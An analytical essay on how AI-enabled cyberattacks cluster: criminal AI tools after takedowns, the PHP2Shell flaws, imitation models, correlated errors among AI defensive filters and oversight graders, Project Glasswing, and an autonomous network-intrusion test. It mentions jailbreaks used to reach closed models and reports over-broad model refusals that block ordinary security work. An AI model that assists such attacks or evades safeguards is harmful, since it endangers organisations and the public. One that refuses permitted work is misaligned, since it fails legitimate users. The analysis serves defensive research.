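The evidence so far suggests that branded chatbots tie relatively few misusers together. Misusers are probably tied together more by their shared reliance on the developers of the few leading models and on free frameworks that many groups adopt at about the same time. Having a variety of sellers does little to weaken these ties if the sellers all use the same models and frameworks.

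### What happens after a takedown

Concentration can help the police, because closing one large service interrupts all its customers. How much crime this prevents depends on how soon they find a replacement. Suppose a service's customers commit 100 thefts a week until a takedown stops them all. If half of the customers still without a tool find a new one each week, the takedown prevents 100 thefts in the first week, 50 in the second and 25 in the third, for an eventual total of about 200. If only a tenth find one each week, it prevents about 1,000. When a service is easy to replace, its customers depend less on their shared supplier, and closing it prevents less crime.

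Criminal chatbots seem easy to replace. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* mentions a widely reported one that soon left the market, and quotes a post in which someone wrote that a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak would give the same results or better. Free programs such as KawaiiGPT also let users carry on without a seller.

ARTEX is a better-documented case, although its developer, Autumn-27, withdrew it voluntarily, taking it off the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October 2026 after reports of attacks. Four weeks later, Censys found 1,465 machines with exposed ARTEX consoles, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. About 650 were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, so there may have been far fewer users than machines. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, found several people still distributing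 copies in late November, and somebody now sells a commercial version called ARTEX PRO.

It is unclear whether the withdrawal reduced use, because there is no comparable count from before 8 October. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the security company Check Point identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX at some point, of which 1,608 were publicly reachable in its November investigation. The operators of the other 37% could have stopped using it, switched to a rival or moved their consoles behind a firewall. Some users already had an alternative, since 70 of the machines that Censys found also ran CyberStrikeAI, a similar tool.

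CyberStrikeAI became public in November 2025. It uses AI to direct more than 100 security tools, and attackers were using it within weeks, according to SC Media's *AI didn’t reinvent hacking, but tools like CyberStrikeAI sure changed it*. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought it in September 2026 and ended the open version in late November because of the abuse. By then GitHub users had made over 1,300 forks (copies that can be developed separately), and some remained available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Many forks probably belong to lawful users or people who never ran the software. It is too early to tell whether attacks with CyberStrikeAI will fall, but anyone with a working copy can keep using it.

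The clearest record of activity before and after a takedown is for Lumma, a rented program that steals saved logins. Lumma is not an AI service, but criminals get AI keys through the same kind of theft. In May 2025, Microsoft and law enforcement agencies seized or blocked about 2,300 of its web domains. The security company Trend Micro found that the number of accounts Lumma targeted had returned to its usual level by July. Lumma's activity fell again in September, after someone published personal details of its alleged operators, and many customers moved to two rivals, Vidar and StealC.

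Lumma's customers were therefore disrupted together for only weeks, first while the operators rebuilt and later while customers changed supplier. Criminal forums recover similarly, often returning at a new address with better security, according to Radware's *From Hackers to Founders* (2026). A takedown can still be worthwhile if defenders use those weeks to replace stolen passwords and keys, because customers who find a new seller will then have fewer stolen credentials that still work.

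## Can one event set off many misusers at once?

Misusers who share no model, tool or seller can still act in the same week if one event affects them all. When somebody discloses a software flaw, every attacker gains the same opening. When a company releases a stronger model, its users can do more. A war or a massacre can give many people a motive. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, for example, many groups of politically motivated hackers took sides within days and began attacking websites.

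A disclosed flaw helps people with different aims, such as spies and fraudsters, whereas an event that makes people angry tends to lead them to attack the same targets. Angry people used to do limited damage online because most of them couldn't hack anything. If an event enrages 10,000 people and one in 1,000 can attack a website, it produces 10 attackers. If AI makes one in 20 able to do so, the same event produces 500.

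### Triggers and imitation

A common trigger affects each misuser separately. Someone who knows about the trigger learns little more from the first attack about whether others will follow, just as the engineer who knew that the email filter was failing learned little from the first theft. With imitation, one misuser's act itself raises the chance that another will act, so even someone who knows about all the outside events learns from each attack that others have become more likely.

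Stopping one misuser can prevent more harm when others would have copied that person than when everyone is reacting to the same event. Suppose 30 people use a chatbot to write threats to schools in one week. If they were all reacting to the same news story, stopping the first would prevent one threat, but if the other 29 were copying earlier threats, stopping the first before anyone heard of it could prevent all 30. Either cause could produce a burst, so a list of threats by date may not be enough to tell which it was.

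### PHP2Shell

The largest recent trigger was a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose server language is known. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without a password.

@IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) traces one of the PHP vulnerabilities back to 2024, when a developer following up on a security audit noticed signs of it. Nobody had found a way to attack it, PHP's developers couldn't agree on a fix, and the work stalled. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day. The security company Wiz reported another attack route on 24 August. Fakti's *Critical vulnerabilities put websites worldwide at risk* reports that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, although a human decided where to look.

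A weakness more than ten years old was therefore found several times within two weeks. The coincidence may be partly due to Patch the Planet, an OpenAI project in which these teams worked with PHP's maintainers. But it also suggests that once models can find a certain kind of flaw, many people will find such flaws at about the same time. Attackers with similar models could find them without waiting for a disclosure.

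PHP's maintainers planned to publish the fixes on 22 October. On 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online, and the maintainers brought the release forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and the security company Chainguard released software containing the fix more than six hours early. According to Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, the first scanning tool named after the flaws appeared about eight hours after the video. By the official release, more than 100 internet addresses had used such tools, which went by more than two dozen names.

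Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. These counts overstate the number of misusers, since one person can send thousands of requests. The senders of about a third of the traffic that Fastly recorded also described it as defensive. Still, the attempts on Amazon's decoy servers varied enough for Amazon to conclude that several attackers were probably involved. Amazon had also recorded one attempt on 17 October, and nobody has explained how that attacker knew about the flaw.

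Defenders reacted to the same event, so sites that no attacker had broken into went offline at the same time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider disconnecting anything they couldn't fix immediately. Dutch and Finnish government bodies and Edinburgh City Council took sites down, and the Wikimedia Foundation took some systems offline. Pages for several BBC programmes were also unavailable. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* also lists London's Metropolitan Police and the Australian cyber agency's website, which carried its own advice on the flaws.

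### Millions of attempts and few known break-ins

On the day of the release, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont predicted "a mass of incidents", according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public reports of widespread exploitation by the afternoon of 26 October. Attackers had taken over one researcher's decoy servers 35 times, but the researcher had deliberately made them easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking PHP2Shell to a break-in at a European government agency. The Free Press Journal's *'Internet Is Going Into Lockdown'* relays a report by The Next Web that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful attempts.

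The first confirmed break-ins came to light later. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that the security company Dream traced 25 compromised servers to Chinese attackers. Their campaign had begun on 23 October, before any break-ins were publicly known. In mid-November, ITPro still reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. A security executive told Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that victims usually confirm a compromise weeks or months afterwards, so more may emerge. One form of the attack reads passwords from a server's memory and may leave no trace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

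The attempts were strongly clustered in time, but known successes have barely risen so far. One reason is that attackers have to adapt an attack to each type of server. An expert quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) said that a common memory protection stopped many attempts, and that most of the public attack programs, many of them written with AI, didn't work reliably on real systems.

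In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, the security company Hacktron tested how much a model's ability matters here. It gave five models an attack that worked on one kind of server and asked them to adapt it to another. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours for $100, and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six hours for $131. Three open-weight models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) each failed after more than 18 hours. Hacktron suggests that attackers mostly have access to open-weight models, and that the gap in ability helped prevent mass exploitation.

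That is plausible, but the controlled test covered only one target, with one reported result per model. The logs that Cisco Talos collected also suggest that hackers mostly use closed models, so if the gap did protect websites, it was probably because safeguards and monitoring kept attackers from using those models' full abilities. Hacktron offers a second explanation, that many attackers have little reason to attack because stolen data is hard to turn into money and crime can lead to prison.

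PHP2Shell is good evidence that one event can make many attackers act together, but it counts against assuming that mass harm must follow. It doesn't show that the attackers' chances of success were independent, because people who copy the same faulty program fail together, and one improvement to it could let them succeed together. The security company Trail of Bits kept private an attack that its head said worked on standard server configurations. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that 32.5 million services still listed vulnerable versions at the end of October. Some were safe, because suppliers often fix software without changing its version number, but publishing a reliable attack could have made October much worse.

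Other flaws disclosed in 2026 were easier to use. *Magento PolyShell* (MacDonald, 2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in the online shop software Magento within hours of its disclosure in March. In July, public tools for attacking a flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, appeared within hours, and signs of attacks soon showed up in customers' systems, according to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026). The number of people who try to use a flaw is therefore a poor guide to the damage, and the amount of work each new target takes seems to matter more.

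### From disclosure to first attack

Attackers exploit flaws much faster than they used to. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites the 2026 edition of Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which put the time at 63 days in 2018 and seven days in 2025. Meanwhile, the median time organisations took to finish installing a patch rose from 32 to 43 days. If both of the latest figures applied to one flaw, half of organisations would still be vulnerable five weeks after attacks began.

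AI probably doesn't explain most of the fall. The security firm Mandiant had already put the average at five days for 2023, when models could do little of this work. Such averages also depend on how analysts treat flaws that attackers use before disclosure. MacDonald, in *Field Notes*, describes a flaw in the hosting software cPanel that attackers quietly probed for 17 days before the software's maker announced it in April 2026.

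AI could further shorten the time from disclosure to attack and, above all, reduce the differences in skill between attackers. Those differences used to spread attacks out over time. An expert might have needed three days to turn a disclosed flaw into a working attack, a competent hacker a month, and most criminals would never have managed it. In *The WordPress Chain Massacre*, Ryan A. (2026) reports using OpenAI's Codex to do attack work in under an hour that would usually take a skilled operator a few weeks. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could immediately recognise the flaw behind the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax and reproduce a known attack on it, though it completed the simulated break-in in only two of five trials. The original breach came months after the flaw's disclosure, and Anthropic expects that such gaps could shrink to hours.

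Suppose 1,000 attackers each try one randomly chosen target after a disclosure, and every attempt on an unpatched target succeeds. In the baseline case, the attempts are spread evenly over ten weeks, and defenders patch at a steady rate over the same ten weeks. On average, half the attempts meet an unpatched target, so 500 succeed, including 95 in the worst week. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up the attackers, the defenders, or both.

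| Attempts spread over | Patching takes | Total successes | Successes in the worst week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 500 | 95 |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 950 | 950 |
| 1 week | 1 week | 500 | 500 |
| 1 week | 1 day | about 70 | about 70 |

If AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, the total stays at 500, but all the successes fall in one week instead of ten. Defenders who only keep pace therefore face worse peaks. To keep the worst week below 95 successes in this example, they have to finish patching in little more than a day.

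PHP2Shell gives some reason to think defenders could move that fast, at least in places. According to OVHcloud's *php2shell*, the hosting company patched more than 6 million websites without their owners doing anything, and wrote its own fixes for eight old PHP versions that had no official fix. Cloudflare gave all its customers, including those who pay nothing, filters against the known attacks. AI also helped PHP's maintainers check reports and reproduce attacks.

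But humans still decided what to change, and AI gave them more decisions to make. @IT reports that, from July onwards, the security team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Services also installed patches unevenly, and faster tools don't help much with servers that nobody maintains. About 4.3 million services upgraded on each of 22 and 23 October, after which the pace fell sharply.

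### A model release that makes an attack possible

The release of a stronger model can also be a trigger. In July 2026, Hacktron was trying to break into OpenAI's user forum, which relied on a vulnerable image-processing program. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an attack that worked with a standard protection switched off, but couldn't make it reliable with the protection on, even after several sessions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July. The team gave the new model the same problem and had a working attack on a local computer within three hours. By the next day they had reached the forum and, through it, an OpenAI employee's account. They reported the weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed its own within about 14 hours.

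This was one team's experience, with skilled people guiding both models, and Hacktron sells security services. But a larger comparison supports the same conclusion. The security company MindFort, citing Anthropic's results, reports that on a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced a full working attack in 131 of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 22. Pedhapati's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* also found a large jump between models tested three months apart.

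Improvements on individual steps multiply when an attack has several difficult steps. If an attack needs one step that succeeds at the Firefox rates, the new model raises the chance of success from 8.8% to 52.4%, about sixfold. If it needs two independent steps of that difficulty, the chance rises from 0.8% to 27%, about 35-fold. A thousand people stuck on the same attack could then get past it in the same week without any contact with each other. On an outside benchmark of 41 browser flaws, Anthropic describes escaping one of the browser's protective layers as a "capability cliff" that only Claude Mythos Preview reliably passed.

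Most misusers probably couldn't have used Opus 5 as Hacktron did. TechRadar's *White hat hackers just breached OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the team had a special version for qualified security practitioners. The ordinary version blocks requests to write such attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*. The release of a well-protected model may therefore affect criminals indirectly. Vetted researchers use it to find flaws, their disclosures arrive close together, and each one prompts attackers to act. With an open-weight release, misusers can use the new ability directly.

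### How imitation multiplies attacks

To describe imitation, statisticians often use a self-exciting model, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Attacks happen at a background rate, μ, and each attack temporarily raises the rate of further ones:

rate at time t = μ + the sum of g(t − s) over all earlier attacks, where s is the time of the earlier attack.

The function g is the extra rate of attacks that one attack adds, and it shrinks as time passes. Adding up g over all later times gives n, the average number of further attacks that one attack directly causes.

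Each of those n attacks causes n more, and so on. One original attack leads to 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n) attacks in all, including itself, as long as n is below 1. If n is 0.5, imitation doubles the number of attacks. If n were 1 or more, the model would have no stable average, and attacks would multiply until potential imitators ran out, lost interest or met better defences.

Imitation also makes the total more variable, because attacks come in families. The number of families in a long period varies as independent events do, with a variance equal to its mean. Family size has a mean of 1/(1 − n) and, if the number of direct imitators varies in the same way, a variance of n/(1 − n)³. The ratio of the total's variance to its mean is the average squared family size divided by the average family size, which is

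n/(1 − n)² + 1/(1 − n) = 1/(1 − n)².

For n = 0.5 the ratio is 4, compared with 1 for rare independent attacks. An average of 10 original attacks a year would lead to an average of 20 attacks in total, with a standard deviation of about 9. If the attacks were independent and also averaged 20 a year, the standard deviation would be about 4.5.

Moderate imitation still has a much milder effect than the shared tool in the earlier example. Suppose there are five original attacks a year and n is 0.5, so the average is again 10. The chance of 50 or more attacks in a year is then about one in 5,000, compared with one in ten for the shared tool. The chance is lower because imitation mostly creates many small clusters, while a shared tool changes everybody's chances for a whole year.

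The danger rises steeply as n approaches 1, and AI could raise n by enabling more would-be imitators to act. Suppose n is 0.3 because only a third of the people an attack inspires can carry one out. The total number of attacks is then about 1.4 times the number of original attacks, and the ratio of variance to mean is about 2. If AI made two thirds of those people able to attack, n would be 0.6, the total would be 2.5 times the original number, and the ratio would be about 6. If all of them became able, n would be 0.9 and the total would be ten times the original number.

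### Evidence of imitation

The best-known estimate of n for mass violence comes from *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015), in which Sherry Towers and colleagues fitted a self-exciting model to American records. They estimated that each mass killing with firearms led to at least 0.3 more, and each school shooting to at least 0.22 more, with the raised risk lasting 13 days on average. They found no such effect for shootings that killed fewer people, perhaps because these get less national news coverage.

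Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek disagreed in *Mass Killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013* (2018), finding no more clustering over two weeks than chance would produce. Even if 25 killings a year fell on random dates, another would follow within 13 days about 59% of the time. A model with a constant background rate can also treat a burst of reactions to one outside event as a chain of imitation, so a positive estimate of n doesn't by itself show that imitation occurred.

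Nobody seems to have published an estimate of n for AI misuse, and there is no good evidence yet that it spreads by imitation. Attackers do copy tools. One PHP2Shell attack kit was more widespread than any other that Fastly saw, and several groups took up ARTEX within months of its release. But a person may download a tool because it works, not because an earlier crime inspired them. A better test would be to count similar attacks by other people in the days after news of a successful AI-assisted attack that revealed no new flaw, tool or method. If those attacks rose above their usual level, imitation would be the most likely explanation.

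Anyone running such a test would also have to count one gang's attacks on 50 companies as the work of a single misuser. Otherwise, the attacks would look like different misusers imitating each other.

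## Does defence with the same models cancel the harm?

Attackers and defenders often use the same AI models. A hacker can have a model search a bank's software for flaws, and the bank can have the same model search first. Google's security researchers, quoted in Tangermann's *AI Tools Are Supercharging Hackers*, expect a battle in which attackers have the "same classes of powerful AI models" as their targets. If both sides gain equally from a model, the average harm may not rise.

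### The offset argument

The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that gets past the defence. Suppose that before AI, attackers make 100 attempts and the defence stops 90% of them, so 10 succeed. AI then lets attackers make 1,000 attempts, of which 100 would get past the old defence. If defenders use AI to stop 99%, 10 succeed, as before.

The defensive offset is the part of AI-assisted harm that AI-assisted defence prevents. In this example it is 90 successful attacks, exactly the number that AI would otherwise have added. Attackers make ten times as many attempts, so defenders "gain equally" only if they let through a tenth of the share they used to. If they stop 98% of attempts instead of 99%, 20 attacks succeed and the harm is twice what it was before AI.

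Defence with the same models will probably offset some harms more than others. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that AI could favour defenders in computer security by helping them rewrite software in safer languages and prove that it works as intended. He sees no equivalent in biology, because nobody can rewrite the human genome to resist viruses.

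Even if defence cancels the added harm on average, many attacks can still succeed at once. Suppose a defence stops, on average, 99% of 1,000 attacks. If its failures are independent, about 10 attacks succeed, and the number almost never exceeds 20. If the failures instead happen all together, with a 1% chance that all 1,000 attacks succeed and a 99% chance that none do, the average is still 10.

A buyer could easily choose the wrong one. In a one-day trial with 1,000 test attacks, the defence with independent failures would let about 10 through. The one that fails everywhere at once would probably stop them all and look better. (For a pathogen, where one success is enough, it really would be better, since it fails only 1% of the time.)

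The damage from a common failure also depends on whether other defences back up the AI. If the older filters are still running and stop 90% of attacks, a failure lets 100 attacks through instead of 1,000. A company that replaces its older filters with AI can therefore have the same average losses as one that adds AI to them, but much larger losses when the AI fails.

Sharing a model can cause many defences to fail together. Attackers may find the same flaws as defenders and use them first, defenders may all miss the same attacks, or defenders may all lose access to the model at once.

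### When both sides find the same flaws

Before AI could find many software flaws, researchers tried to measure how often two parties discover the same one. They wanted to know whether a government that kept a flaw secret for spying was leaving its own citizens exposed. The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) analysed more than 200 exploits that a private group had built between 2002 and 2016, all using zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public fix. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock, compared with 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years.

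Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap might be low because people who build exploits privately and people who report flaws look for different flaws and use different methods. Automated testing, for example, often finds different flaws from those an expert finds by reading code.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) got a higher figure in *Taking Stock*, which covered more than 2,600 flaws, mostly in widely used products. Independent parties had rediscovered 12.7% of the flaws overall, and 21.9% of those in Android between 2016 and 2017. For Android and Chrome, over 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* that an earlier version of the paper had overcounted for Chrome, because many duplicates came from Google's own automated testing system or from one person reporting twice.

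Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out other problems with the RAND figure. The dataset is small and may be unusual, and it covers only how often flaws became public, so it misses any that a rival spy agency found and kept secret. Clary adds that the true risk from rivals could also be lower, since they may search different software.

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because people no longer search in such different ways. A contributor to the Linux kernel's security list, posting as wtarreau (2026), wrote in *Significant raise of reports* that the list used to receive two or three reports a week but since January had received five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, two people now reported the same bug, which had "never happened before". In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable"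 (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*). He explained that different people were "finding the same things with the same tools" (Linux Pro Magazine, *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*).

Duplicates could become more common just because there are more reports, even if AI doesn't make people converge. The number of pairs of reports grows with the square of the number of reports, so the roughly twentyfold rise in reports to the Linux list means about 400 times as many pairs. If duplicates used to turn up once a year, the extra volume alone would make them roughly daily. But Torvalds's explanation is plausible too, and the duplicates aren't confined to Linux. In an April exchange on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), Clemens Lang reported that several independent groups using AI had found the same flaws while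 fixes were still secret.

Defenders who search with the attackers' model are more likely to find the same flaws, and this overlap can help them. Suppose attackers are going to find 100 flaws in a program this year, and the program's developers find and fix 100 first. If 6% of the flaws are the same, attackers lose only 6 of them, but if 60% are the same, they lose 60.

The advantage depends on finishing first, though. Suppose attackers and defenders find a flaw on the same day. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives an average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw that its model found in open-source software, and Verizon put the median time for organisations to finish installing a patch at 43 days. Half of organisations would still be exposed after 57 days. The exploit builders Ablon and Bogart studied needed a median of 22 days to make a flaw usable, which would have left them 35 days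 to attack, while an attacker whose model does the same work in a day would have 56 days.

Duplicate discovery also undermines the usual way of giving defenders a lead. Researchers normally report a flaw privately and keep it under embargo until a fix is ready. On the Openwall list, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that people should treat any flaw found with AI as already public, because somebody else asking a similar question will get a similar answer. Linux has taken a similar approach, and its documentation now requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly. This saves maintainers from sorting through duplicate private reports, but it also reveals each flaw to attackers the day it is reported, including those who would never have found it.

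### When defenders miss the same attacks

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers that more than 350 models gave, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more possible answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

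On the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. This difference is small compared with the 30-point gap between average agreement and chance. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their companies and designs differed.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm picks a language model at random and interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms chose applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% isn't purely a measure of error. But the result suggests that an attack that gets past one company's AI filter would get past many others.

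The 60% figure can't be used directly for a filter, because a filter has only one way to miss an attack. What matters is how often two filters both miss. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built their measure of similarity on an older one that captures this, called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

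Here, two models agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. Take two filters that each miss 10% of phishing emails. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the emails and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, and 5.5% of the emails must get past both filters instead of 1%. For two equally accurate filters, k equals the correlation ρ between their failures.

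Goel and colleagues extended the measure to account for which wrong answer a model gives and how confident it is. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only multiple-choice tasks and didn't establish what causes the similarity.

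They also found that a model grading other models' answers gives higher marks to models similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy. So if a company has one model write its software and a similar model check it, the second may approve the first one's mistakes.

Neither study tested security work. The closest evidence is Nogueira and colleagues' finding that programs written by different models tend to fail the same tests. Mozilla's experience with the Firefox browser is also suggestive. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Many of the 271 flaws were probably in Firefox 148 too, in which case any defender relying on Opus 4.6 could have missed them.

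Attackers relying on Opus 4.6 could have missed them as well, so a shared blind spot does little harm while everyone has the same model. But when an attacker gets a better model, or a person notices what the models miss, all the defenders are exposed at once, without warning.

An attacker can exploit a filter's blind spot without understanding it. A fraudster can send a hundred versions of an email and see which ones arrive. If thousands of companies use the same model to screen their mail, a version that reaches one inbox will probably reach the rest, and anyone who buys it from the fraudster gains the same advantage.

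Layers of AI defence inside one company can also share a weakness. Gleave warns that activation probes, detectors that take little compute and read a model's internal state, reduce the benefit of having several layers, because a trick that changes that state can affect all the defences that depend on it.

### When defenders lose the model together

Defenders can also lose access to a model. The provider might have an outage, or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June. A fraudster running a model with its safeguards removed on their own computer would be unaffected.

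Suppose an AI defence stops 99% of attacks but is unavailable for one day in every hundred, and attackers spread 1,000 attacks evenly over a hundred days. All 10 attacks on the day of the outage succeed, along with about 10 of the others, for a total of about 20. But outages are often public. If attackers notice and shift their attacks so that 200 fall on that day, 208 succeed. If an older filter that stops 90% of attacks is still running during the outage, the total falls to 28.

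Attackers who wait for an outage therefore raise the average as well as the spread. The calculation for a randomly failing defence, which gave a mean of 10 either way, assumed that attackers couldn't tell when it would fail.

A model can also refuse to help while running normally. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, investigators had to use an open-weight model for part of their analysis because the closed models refused, according to Gleave. He also says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, he was switched to a less capable model because the filter treated it as a biology question. Such wide safety margins may be tolerable in biology, but in computer security they block a lot of ordinary work, because writing malicious code that hides inside an operating system is much like writing a normal driver.

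A stricter filter is therefore a shared cause of failures among lawful users. When a provider tightens one, every security team that uses the model may find that it no longer analyses malware, perhaps in the middle of an attack. Anthropic addresses this with a verification programme that lifts some restrictions for security professionals. The programme helps teams that enrolled beforehand, but probably not an unenrolled school that discovers a network break-in on a Sunday night.

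### What defenders found with a head start

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, is the largest public attempt to put defenders ahead of attackers. It began in April 2026, and by 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were high or critical.

Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and published figures for each stage of the work:

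| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

If the rest were confirmed at the same rate as those already checked, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be real and serious. The 75 fixes were about 2% of that number. Anthropic says the count of fixes was early and probably missed some, but also that maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to slow down.

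Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that developers had fixed almost none of the flaws. He also criticised Anthropic for withholding details and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results and can't publish details of unfixed flaws without helping attackers, so outsiders have to take much of what it reports on trust. Its claim about overloaded maintainers is easier to believe, because Linux developers independently made the same complaint.

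If Schneier is right that other models find flaws just as well, the head start was smaller than Anthropic believed, and the backlog of unfixed flaws is more worrying. In May, that backlog held 455 reported flaws. At Ablon and Bogart's old rate of 0.87% per 90 days, outsiders would rediscover about 4 of them in that time. If AI has raised the rate to 20%, which is only a guess, they would rediscover 91.

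Defenders fix flaws faster when they own the code, because they don't have to wait for volunteers to accept a report and write a patch. Companies using Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. Some defensive uses need no patch. At one partner bank, Mythos helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account. That is a single case, and Anthropic doesn't say how much fraud the model misses.

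### A network test without defenders

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of a test that shows how far AI-driven attacks have advanced. The test used a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network's research systems without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168.

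Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a true success rate of around 80% could still succeed 12 times out of 12, but the pattern suggests that whether an attack on this network works depends much more on the choice of model than on luck. If many attackers used such a model on similar networks, their successes would probably rise together when it became available.

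The test can't show whether defence would offset this, because the network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and no person or AI was responding to alarms. The institute had also turned off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team. The centre still considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

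Measuring the offset would require adding defenders to the same test. If an AI defender using the attacker's model stopped most runs, the offset would be large on average. Repeating the test on many networks, some defended by that model and others by a different one, would show whether the defence also fails in the same places.

### How much early access can do

The National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. If the lag is five months, or 150 days, and a fix takes two weeks to write and another 43 days to reach half of organisations, then flaws that defenders report in the first 93 days will be fixed at half of organisations before the open-weight model arrives. This head start is a substantial benefit, but it doesn't help with flaws that are still waiting to be checked, and the slower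 half of organisations remain exposed.

The length of defenders' lead is uncertain. AISI, the UK institute, cautioned that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match more recent jumps in ability, so defenders might have longer. They have less time against attackers who use stolen keys or a jailbreak to access a closed model.

Early access also has drawbacks. Somebody has to choose who gets it, and small organisations benefit only if the software they use gets fixed. The fixes arrive in bulk. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. If an organisation's staff can install only a fixed number of patches a month, five times as many would take 215 days instead of 43. Gleave says that some hospitals already take more than a year to install patches, while the National Cyber Security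 Centre now advises doing so within hours.

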